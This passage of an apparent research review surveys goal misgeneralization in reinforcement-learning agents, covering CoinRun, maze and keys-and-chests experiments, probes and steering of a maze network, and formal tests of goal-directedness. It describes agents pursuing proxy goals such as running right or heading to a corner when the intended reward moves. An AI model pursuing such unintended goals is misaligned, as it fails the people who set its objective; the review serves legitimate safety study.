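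| Maze II | One yellow diagonal line at a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Chose the yellow gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of their way for keys they could not use |

In CoinRun, the team trained agents on Procgen's standard levels and changed the test levels. In Maze I, they restricted the training mazes and tested agents on the standard game, which places the cheese at random. The CoinRun result therefore applies to agents trained in the usual way, while the Maze I result applies to agents whose training was deliberately narrow.

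The 2022 version keeps the four experiments of 2021 but changes some details. It also adds several tests, including a formal test of whether a failing agent acts as if it had any goal.

### The moved coin

On its way to the right end, the CoinRun agent picked up the moved coin only when it happened to run into it.

To test how stable this behavior was, the team trained a series of agents on levels in which 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the coins lay at random places. For each agent, they counted a capability failure when it died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin but reached the end. These counts correspond to d and m in the example of Agents A and B.

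Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and randomizing it in more levels helped more. The average return during training would have barely differed between the two goals. If an agent that ignores coins still hits half of the randomly placed ones, it loses 10 points in 1% of levels, which lowers its average return by 0.1 out of a possible 10. Over 200 million steps, that small loss was apparently enough to steer training away from the proxy.

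In 2021 the team counted capability failures and wrong-goal failures on test levels with randomly placed coins. A reader noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of random coins in training rose. The reader suggested that some agents had learned something more complicated than running right but were not yet good at it. If so, wrong-goal failures fell partly because some agents died or got stuck before they could run past a coin.

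The 2022 version still measures goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins, but it now measures capability failure on the training levels, where most coins are at the end. This gives a cleaner measure of basic skill, since an agent on those levels needs the same running and jumping whichever goal it has. But it measures skill without the shift, and readers can no longer add the two rates together or work out how often agents died once the coin had moved. The goal misgeneralization count partly makes up for this, because an agent has to survive a whole changed level to be counted as reaching the end.

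#### Coins collected by accident

Langosco and colleagues estimated how many coins an agent collects by accident by measuring how often it would run into an invisible one. This gave them a baseline for a "fully misgeneralizing" policy, which ignores the coin.

Even the agent that had trained with every coin at the end did better than this baseline. It reached the end without the coin less often than a policy that ignored coins would. Langosco and colleagues report the difference without explaining it. Most likely, the agent had learned a slight attraction to coins, too weak to turn it around but strong enough to change its path when a coin was close. An unfamiliar coin in the middle of a level may instead have confused the agent and made it die or get stuck more often, which would also lower the wrong-goal rate. A count of deaths on the random-coin levels would help to settle this, but the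 2022 version counts deaths on the other levels.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment with the same amount of training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained policy that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%.

Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points came only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Their baseline can't distinguish this from a slight attraction to coins, because a random policy has neither the skill nor the attraction. The invisible-coin baseline is better suited to the question, as long as its policy is as skilled as the trained agent. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that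 one of the original researchers confirmed the difference in baselines and considered their scoring reasonable.

Collecting 59.13% of the coins would give a score of only about 0.18 on Procgen's normalized scale. In one level where the agent missed the coin, it reached the right wall and jumped up and down against it while the coin was in plain view behind the agent. The coin's visibility matters because agents in the original experiments had no memory and chose each action from the current image alone. Such an agent could fail to turn back for a coin that had dropped out of view, even if it would have pursued one it could see.

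Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE, a proprietary algorithm their company was promoting. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward. From this, the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right side. After a person chose the first, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps and got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. Outsiders cannot inspect the algorithm, but the result suggests that an agent could learn to get many of the missed coins with a little more training, which is roughly the test of capability that Shah and colleagues proposed.

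#### Variety of the right kind

Shah and colleagues also reproduced the failure, then placed every training coin at random within the rightmost 20% of the level instead of scattering a few coins across all of it. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in the test levels, including the 80% where it had never encountered one. Training therefore didn't have to cover the test conditions, as long as it included enough levels in which running to the end was not the same as getting the coin.

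#### Changed contrast

Langosco and colleagues used altered image contrast in their slides as an example of a plain capability failure. Unlike moving the coin, changing the contrast does not make the goals conflict. If the coin is still at the right end, a wrong goal cannot explain why an agent fails to get there, so the agent must have lost some of its ability to make out the level or respond to it.

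Moving the coin leaves the obstacles just as easy to see and jump over. The slides describe the danger in that case as a "non-random failure, targeted at achieving a goal".

### What the actor and the critic had learned

The CoinRun results fit other proxies besides "go to the right end." The coin always lay beside a wall during training, so the agent could have learned to get the coin, to reach the wall or to keep moving right, all of which lead to the same behavior on the training levels. Moving the coin separates the first goal from the other two, but it does not show whether the agent learned to reach the wall or just to move right.

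The team could investigate this further because a PPO agent has two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the value of the current situation, meaning the return the agent can expect from then on. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor. In these agents the two parts shared most of one neural network, but the actor did not use the critic's estimate when choosing a move, so they could learn different things.

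Langosco and colleagues first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The team also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they cautioned that these maps alone did not rule out some influence from the coin.

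They then made the end wall permeable. The agent kept moving right through the wall in all 114 cases in which it reached it. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training.

The critic had thus learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". In 2021 they had concluded only that both the actor and the critic favored the end of the level over the coin, and they thought it plausible that the critic also responded to the coin. The permeable wall let them distinguish the two proxies. A behavioral objective concerns what an agent does, so "move right" is the better description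 of this agent's objective.

This means that even if the critic had learned to value coins correctly, the actor might still have learned a shortcut that worked equally well in training. Testers can also misjudge an agent's goal if they infer it from the agent's value estimates. Anyone who relied on the critic would have predicted that this agent would stop at the wall.

Readings of an agent's internals can also depend on the test conditions. In 2021 the team examined a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published. On ordinary levels, coins appeared to raise its critic's estimates, which might have suggested that the agent had learned the intended goal. On levels with a moved coin, this effect generally disappeared, and the agent ran past the coin as the team's own agents did. The comparison is imperfect because the agent had trained on the original game, while the moved-coin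 levels came from Procgen's slightly different version, so more than the coin's position had changed.

### Cheese in the corner

In the first maze experiment, the agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the team always put the cheese in the upper right corner. When they later moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. This repeats the coin experiment's result in another game, with a place instead of a direction as the proxy. The mazes have many branches, so finding the way to the corner of a new maze takes skill.

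For the 2022 version, the team trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in the upper right corner, which they widened in steps from a single cell to 16 cells on a side. Agents trained with a wider region more often found cheese that lay anywhere in the maze. But the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the team found somewhat surprising because the corner was by then no longer a reliable guide to the reward.

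This result is less reassuring than the one from CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels helped a lot. It is not clear why the mazes needed so much more variety. The random coins in CoinRun could lie anywhere in a level, whereas the training cheese never left its region, so a mouse that headed for the corner first always had only a short search left. But Shah and colleagues also kept their coins close to the end of the level, and their agent still learned to find coins everywhere. The amount of variety needed seems to depend on the game, and a designer can't assume that an agent will stop relying on a proxy as soon as the proxy becomes imperfect.

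### Color against shape

CoinRun and Maze I test whether the agent follows a visual feature or a position or direction. The second maze experiment removes position as a cue and tests color against shape. In the 2022 version, the agent learns to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then must choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In the 2021 version, it trains on a yellow gem, then chooses between a yellow star and a red gem.

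In both versions, the agents mostly followed color. In 2022 they chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. The team excluded cases in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, and noted that it occasionally got stuck in a corner. The preference is clear for this pair of objects but may not hold for others. In Brown and Young's later maze study, shape tended to matter more than color.

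It is harder to say that the agent did anything wrong here, because nobody had decided during training whether the reward was for yellow things or for lines. Langosco and colleagues therefore say that choosing the gem is goal misgeneralization if the designers meant the agent to collect lines, and a success if they meant it to collect yellow objects. To compute a return from these choices, a benchmark's designers would have to decide afterwards which object should have earned the reward, and the agent would score about 89% or 11% depending on their decision. The experiment measures the inductive bias that determines the agent's choice when the training data do not.

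### Keys and chests

The last experiment modifies Heist, another Procgen game, based on an idea from the researcher Matthew Barnett. A maze contains keys and chests. The agent collects keys and opens chests by touching them, and opening a chest uses up one key. Only opening chests earns reward.

In training there are twice as many chests as keys. The number of keys limits the agent's reward, so it does well by collecting every key it can find, and it comes across plenty of chests along the way. In the test there are twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys are useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The game displays the collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally an agent noticed them and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

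Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Keys are only a means to the reward, but an agent comes across them more often than it is rewarded, which may have made them easier to learn from. A reader of the 2021 results wondered whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" would fit equally well. That would be a milder failure, because the agent would still pursue the chests, only in the wrong order. In some episodes agents chased the keys on display and left chests unopened, which is evidence against the milder reading, but the team calls these episodes occasional and does not give a count.

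In Keys and Chests, the proxy never perfectly matched the intended goal, even in training. An agent that collected keys and avoided chests would have earned nothing, so training must have taught it at least something about chests. Keys and Chests is therefore more like many real tasks than CoinRun is, but its results are harder to interpret because the agent's behavior includes much of the intended goal.

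The return measures this failure poorly. If an agent collects useless keys and then opens every chest, it earns the same total reward as an agent that goes straight to the chests. Its discounted return is only slightly lower, since with the discount factor of 0.999 used in the experiment, a 50-step detour reduces the value of the last chest by about 5%. An agent distracted for the whole episode loses far more. The average return was much lower in the test than in training, but the two are hard to compare without knowing how many chests an ideal agent could have opened in each. Counting the surplus keys an agent picks up while it still has a chest to open would measure the failure more directly.

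### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the agent in the maze experiments is accurately described as having learned the wrong goal, "go to the corner", by looking inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Out of 15 networks, it mainly studies one with about 3.5 million parameters, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 cells.

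The researchers first studied the mouse's behavior. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and the corner are the same at first, then split at a point they called the decision square. From a sample of 10,000 mazes, they kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the region used in training. The mouse's route in these mazes can help distinguish between the two goals. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

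This agent pursued the intended goal more often than not. That fits the finding that wider training regions help, but it also means that a single wrong goal describes the network badly. To find out whether the mouse's choice was random, Mini and colleagues tried to predict it from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. Using the distances therefore eliminated more than a third of the errors.

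The straight-line distance to the cheese, the most interesting of the three factors, helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. If the agent simply maximized discounted reward, its choice would depend only on the number of steps, since it cannot walk through walls. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. They report that these patterns were mostly consistent across more than a dozen of the networks.

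#### Moving the cheese in the network's activations

They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of these channels, high values appeared wherever the cheese was. To test what these channels did, the researchers replaced their values with those from a different maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but apparently other information too.

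When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 values in this layer to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This did not work for every location, and the mouse was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

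The researchers also recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to take the path to the cheese, and in many cases seemed to stop the network from registering cheese at that location. Adding it had no effect, so it probably does not represent a general desire for cheese that can be turned up or down. The researchers made a second vector, for the top right corner, by comparing a maze with a copy in which the path extended higher up. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make this less likely. Turner, who supervised the study, reports in a separate post that the two vectors also work in combination, which allows "limited but substantial" control.

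#### One goal or several

Mini and colleagues interpret the network as having several goals that depend on context. The experiments support this interpretation fairly well. The same network steers the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, the choice is partly predictable, and the researchers could weaken one tendency and strengthen the other in the same maze. There may be more than two goals, because in some mazes the mouse ended up at neither place.

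A single reward function could explain why the number of steps matters, but it does not easily explain the effect of straight-line distance. Langosco and colleagues allow the behavioral objective R′ to be any reward function, so it could give a large reward for the corner and a smaller one for cheese. The agent would then choose whichever had the higher reward after discounting, which depends on the number of steps. To explain the effect of straight-line distance as well, one would have to make R′ depend on how the maze looks from the mouse's position, and R′ would then do little more than list what the mouse does.

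The study leaves open what happened in the original Maze I experiment. That agent trained with the cheese in one fixed cell, so the corner was a perfect proxy for the cheese and the mouse did not need to look for it. The network trained with the 5 by 5 region had to find cheese within a small area, so cheese-tracking channels would have helped it during training. "Go to the corner" may therefore describe the first agent fairly but not the second.

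The mouse's goal depends on context, since it is more likely to go for cheese near the corner than for cheese far from it. The rate of goal misgeneralization that a benchmark measures therefore depends on where the testers put the cheese. Testers would conclude that the network had almost learned the intended goal if they mostly put the cheese near the corner, and that it had learned the wrong one if they mostly put it far away. Reporting the rate separately for each distance would avoid this disagreement.

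## A test of whether a failing agent has a goal at all

The critique of single scores assumes that an agent can keep its competence while losing its goal, or the reverse. The maze network casts doubt on this assumption, because the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the corner and sometimes to neither. A skeptic might conclude that it had no goal, only habits that used to work. In the 2022 version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues added a formal test of whether an agent that scores badly is acting as if it had a goal. They adapted the test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which proposed a method for deciding whether any system is better described as an agent or a device.

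### Agents and devices

An observer can predict a system's behavior by treating it as a device and describing which output follows which input, or by treating it as an agent with a goal, which is called the intentional stance. Physics predicts a falling stone's path better than the intentional stance does, because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well even when it only reacts to the current position. A full description of its reactions would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

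Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They compute how probable a system's recorded actions would be if it were a device, averaging over many possible devices, and if it were an agent, averaging over many possible goals. They give the two descriptions equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each given the actions.

They tried this on a small grid with four colored balloons, moving a triangle by hand. In this world, a device's move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons and sometimes takes a wrong step. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

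| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

On the third path, the triangle wasted 30 steps but still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and the triangle was unlikely to get there by accident. This matters for the critique because it shows that the method can recognize a goal behind fairly clumsy behavior.

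### The definition of 2022

Langosco and colleagues write τ for a trajectory, the record of what an agent did in one episode. They define an agent mixture and a device mixture:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here η_agt(R) is the prior probability of the reward function R, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ. The second line does the same for devices d. With equal priors on the two descriptions, the probability that the system is an agent is

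p(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Under their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories in the changed environment. An observer can then ask which goal the agent has, using the posterior over goals:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

A goal becomes more probable the better it predicts the agent's trajectory and the more plausible it was beforehand. Suppose an agent takes ten steps on a grid. All ten are the best step toward the goal's old location, but four are wrong for its new location. Suppose also that an agent takes the single best step toward its destination with probability 0.9 and each of the three other steps with probability 0.1/3. Each of those four steps is then 27 times more probable if the agent is heading for the old location. The other six are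 equally probable either way, so if the two destinations were equally plausible at the start, the odds in favor of the old location are 27⁴ to 1, or about 531,000 to 1.

### Four kinds of path

Orseau joined the project and ran the experiment on a 20 by 20 grid. The possible goals were the accessible cells of the grid, all equally likely beforehand. The devices were again simple rules that responded to the kind of cell ahead. The experiment used no neural network. The team constructed the paths by rule so that they knew in advance which kind of behavior each represented.

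| Type | Rule for constructing the path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | p(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Shortest path from a random start to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | The goal moves, but the path still leads to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves for 50 steps, unless the path meets the old route and follows it to the goal | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
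| Robust | Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The goal-misgeneralization paths simulate the mouse that went to the corner after the cheese had moved, and the capability-failure paths simulate an agent that has memorized one route and gets lost anywhere else.

For the capability failure, the ratio of the two probabilities is e⁻⁷² / e⁻⁶⁹ = e⁻³, or about 0.050, so the probability of "agent" is 0.050 / 1.050, or about 0.047. The table gives 0.0674, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.6 between the logarithms instead of 3. Rounding can explain this, because numbers that round to 72 and 69 can differ by anything from 2 to 4, giving probabilities between about 0.02 and 0.12. For goal misgeneralization, the difference is 15.9 in the other direction, so the path is about 8 million times more probable under the agent description.

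The label "device" is a little misleading for the capability failure. Fifty random choices among four moves have a probability of 4⁻⁵⁰, whose negative natural logarithm is about 69.3. The device mixture scores 69, so it explains these paths about as well as random choice does. The agent's behavior follows neither a simple rule nor a goal, and the test yields the label "device" only because the agent description does slightly worse.

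The test classifies both the misgeneralizing policy and the robust policy as agents, with the same probability to four decimal places. It can show that an agent has some goal, but testers still need the intended reward to tell whether that goal is the intended one. This is why Definition 2.1 includes low test reward. A benchmark would have to report both the return and the probability of "agent".

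### Goals missing from the list

The result depends on which goals and devices the testers include. In the 2018 experiments, a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, although an observer might have described it as wanting to avoid walls. Langosco and colleagues attribute the goal "move right" to their CoinRun agent, but on an empty grid the test could class an agent with that goal as a device too, because "repeat your last move" would explain its behavior perfectly. In CoinRun itself, the agent also has to dodge monsters and time its jumps, so a list of its reactions would be long and the test would probably favor the agent description, as with AlphaGo. Langosco and colleagues did not apply the test to their trained agents.

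An agent with more than one goal can also fail the test. Orseau and colleagues moved the triangle toward one balloon, then turned it toward another before it arrived. When they assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the path scored 92.14 as an agent and 64.49 as a device, where lower is better. When they allowed agents to switch goals, the agent score fell to 30.30, and the path was classified as an agent's. The 2022 experiment did not allow switching, so a mouse that started toward the corner and then went after nearby cheese might count as a device, even if it pursued both skilfully.

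Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large, complex environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system made of several agents doesn't fit naturally into either category. Orseau and colleagues considered including every computable device, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions, to avoid having to choose a list. But a sufficiently general programming language can describe any agent as a device by adding a program that works out what the agent would do, so the device description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of that program. They present the test's result as a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

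### One behavior, many possible goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises a more basic objection. The paper is about inferring what people want from what they do, but its argument applies to any system. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the system's skill, bias and irrationality. A pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

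Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Agent B, which ran past 70 coins in the invented example, might be an expert at reaching the far end, in which case its goal has misgeneralized. It might equally want coins but have a planner that is hopeless at getting them anywhere but the far end, which would be a capability failure.

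Distinguishing cases don't remove this ambiguity. They help when testers can assume that an agent is good at achieving its goal, because two goals then require different behavior. Without that assumption, testers could watch Agent B in every possible level and still explain all its behavior with either goal.

Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't identify the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any pair of planner and reward that explains π must contain enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than π. One combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for all others, which is the bottle cap's objective in mathematical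 form. A sensible explanation must also specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were, so its program is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and call it a conjecture.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a skilled planner with reward R explains a policy, then a planner that always chooses the worst action under reward −R explains it too, and the second description is barely longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

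The grid experiment makes such an assumption. Its agents choose the best step except for random errors. This rules out the absurd planners but also systematic weaknesses, so an agent that never learned to turn around would look like one that wants to go right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any algorithm for inferring a reward needs a model of how behavior relates to it, and that for people the true relationship is very complex.

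### Evidence beyond behavior

In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, a reader asked why two axes are better than one if behavior can't be split into a planner and a reward. The reader who had offered the robot example replied that the theorem only rules out splitting behavior naively, without further assumptions, and that "we have additional information all the time". People can often tell whether someone failed through incompetence or because they wanted something else. With AI systems, researchers can often make a good guess by trying a different prompt or a little fine-tuning.

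This reply is compatible with the theorem and seems right for many practical cases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the system's policy and environment perfectly. Fine-tuning adds a different kind of evidence because it shows how easily training can turn one policy into another. If Agent B learned to turn back for coins after fine-tuning on a few levels, it would be strange to say it had lacked the skill. This inference still assumes that a network could already nearly do whatever it learns quickly, but that is a weaker assumption than near-perfect planning.

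William Saunders, a reader who posted as William_S, wanted a measure of competence that depended less on human judgment and was closer to the system's own concepts. He proposed counting the training steps a new system needs to match the old one on an inferred reward. This handles one kind of trivial goal well. The inferred goal of the agent stuck at the top of its upside-down map might be "stay here", but a new system would learn that almost at once, so the count would be low.

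Complicated but aimless behavior is harder to exclude. Suppose an agent follows an arbitrary table of moves and the inferred reward is for following the table. A new system might need a long time to learn the table, so the agent would appear highly competent. Saunders also suggested training the new system to copy the behavior directly, without inferring a reward, but he was less sure how to tell when the copy had become as competent as the original. He raised the possibility of using a discriminator, a second model that tries to tell the two apart.

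### A blurred boundary

Commenting on Hubinger's 2020 definitions, Rohin Shah doubted that there is a clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, so he preferred not to separate the two as much as Hubinger did. Another reader imagined a well-intentioned researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI system, and could not say in what sense this researcher lacked capability robustness.

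Tree Gridworld, an experiment that Shah later published with others, shows how blurred the boundary can be. An agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left. The agent learns continuously, in a world that never resets. At first it chops so poorly that improving always increases its reward. Then it becomes good enough to cut down nearly every tree, earns almost nothing for a long time, and eventually learns to leave some standing.

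Shah and colleagues view this as goal misgeneralization, in which the agent learned "chop as fast as possible" as a proxy for "chop sustainably". Another reading is that the agent lacked foresight, which is a capability. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent could have learned the intended behavior with a little tuning. Its slow recovery makes that doubtful, although it may have been slow because it had few trees to learn from.

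Capability failures are easier to distinguish from goal misgeneralization when an agent has separate parts for predicting outcomes and evaluating them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a transition model, which predicts the results of its actions, and a reward model, which scores those results. A better transition model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently for the wrong outcome.

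Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied other planning agents, which imagine future states and use them as targets. Some of these targets are impossible to reach, but most such agents pursue them anyway. The resulting behavior is often erratic, so it looks like incompetence, but it also serves a target that the designers never intended. Zhao trained an evaluator to estimate whether a target is feasible and let the agent reject infeasible ones, which significantly improved the performance of several kinds of planning agents. This change could plausibly make both capability and objective failures rarer, though better performance alone wouldn't show how much each had declined.

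### Newer measures of goal-directedness

Since 2022, researchers have proposed several other ways to measure how strongly a system pursues goals. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) test whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few situations. They wanted a definition that was simpler and easier to compute than earlier ones, and tested it in toy environments. Using only sparse rewards helps rule out trivial goals, such as doing whatever the agent already does, because a function that rewards every action the agent takes is not sparse.

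*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how far a system pursues one particular goal or any goal from a given family. Testers can avoid the bottle-cap problem by defining goals over the states of the world and leaving out the system's actions, which allows a goal such as "be at the far end" but excludes "press the buttons that this agent presses". The paper applies the measure to policies in small-scale experiments. It also proposes using a network's internal activations to define the candidate goals, which would take more than behavior into account.

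For language models, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates competence from goal pursuit by measuring the relevant capabilities first. It then compares a model's performance on a whole task with what those capabilities should allow. A score of 1 means the model made full use of them, and 0 means it did no better than chance. One of the tasks is to build a tower from blocks. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

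This comes close to the separate measure of competence that a benchmark needs, without assuming that the system is a near-perfect planner. A score above 1 would show that testers had underestimated the model's capabilities. But the model receives its task as part of its input, and the score measures only how fully it pursues that task. A low score could mean that the model stopped partway or that it pursued a different goal, and testers would have to score it on that other goal as well to tell which.

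## Scoring an agent against both goals: the 2025 grid-world study

In July 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported a study of agents in grid mazes. They scored each agent twice on the same test levels, once by the intended goal and once by a proxy goal they had specified beforehand. They also controlled the share of training levels that distinguished the two goals. The 2021 experiments had shown that an agent can learn the wrong goal when no training levels distinguish it from the intended one. The new study measured how rare those distinguishing levels can be before an agent learns the wrong goal.

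### Levels that distinguish two goals

In the simplest of the study's environments, a mouse earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The proxy goal, which training never rewards, would pay 1 for reaching the top left corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by comparing the policies that are best for each goal:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.
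- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than C.

When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to both is the same, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can fully achieve the proxy goal without achieving the intended one at all, by going to the corner and waiting there until time runs out.

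Unlike Friedl and colleagues' definition of ambiguous training, this requirement applies in only one direction, because training discourages the proxy only where pursuing it reduces the agent's reward. As a result, a level where walls enclose the cheese is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies, since no policy can earn any reward. If walls enclose the corner instead, every policy is equally good by the proxy goal, including one that avoids the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing. The paper's full term is "possibly" distinguishing, because a particular agent that pursues the proxy may still do well by the intended goal.

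In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, C-distinguishing levels become more common after training. They make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the main 2021 experiments, α was exactly 0.

### A near-optimal policy that ignores the cheese

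Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds one whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, then in deployment at least one policy within this tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal but falls short of the best return on the intended goal by more than βC.

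Suppose α is 0.01 and ε is 0.02. Out of 1,000 training levels, 990 have the cheese in the corner and 10 have it elsewhere. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the 990 levels and at most 1 in each of the other 10, so its average loss is at most 10/1,000 = 0.01. That is within the tolerance ε, so training may stop. Now suppose β is 0.9 and C is 0.8. The mouse loses more than 0.8 in nine out of ten deployment levels, so its average loss is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the best possible average were 0.95, the mouse would average less than 0.23.

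The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. It leaves out inductive bias, so it doesn't show how likely training is to find this policy instead of one that goes to the cheese. A stricter tolerance, such as ε = 0.005, would exclude the policy, because the mouse loses more than 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 on average in training.

### Regret and the second theorem

The average return hides the mouse's failure because the levels where it fails are rare. One remedy is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible there. Regret measures this shortfall. If V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ by the intended goal, the regret is

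G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. The study discounts rewards by 0.999 per step, so if the cheese is 11 steps away, the best possible return is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99. A mouse that sits in the corner earns 0 and has a regret of 0.99. If walls enclose the cheese, the best possible return is 0, and so is the regret. A low return can come from an impossible level, but a high regret can't.

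Minimax expected regret is a training objective built on this measure. An imagined adversary examines the agent's policy and picks the mixture of levels that gives it the highest expected regret. The aim is to find the policy that keeps this worst-case regret as low as possible. If a mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can fill the mixture entirely with levels where the cheese is far from the corner, however rare they were in the original training set.

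By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0, and a policy within ε of that optimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε. Its regret in deployment can't be higher, because the deployment levels are one of the mixtures the adversary could have picked. With ε at 0.02, a mouse trained this way loses at most 0.02 in deployment, whatever α and β are, while the mouse in the earlier example lost more than 0.72.

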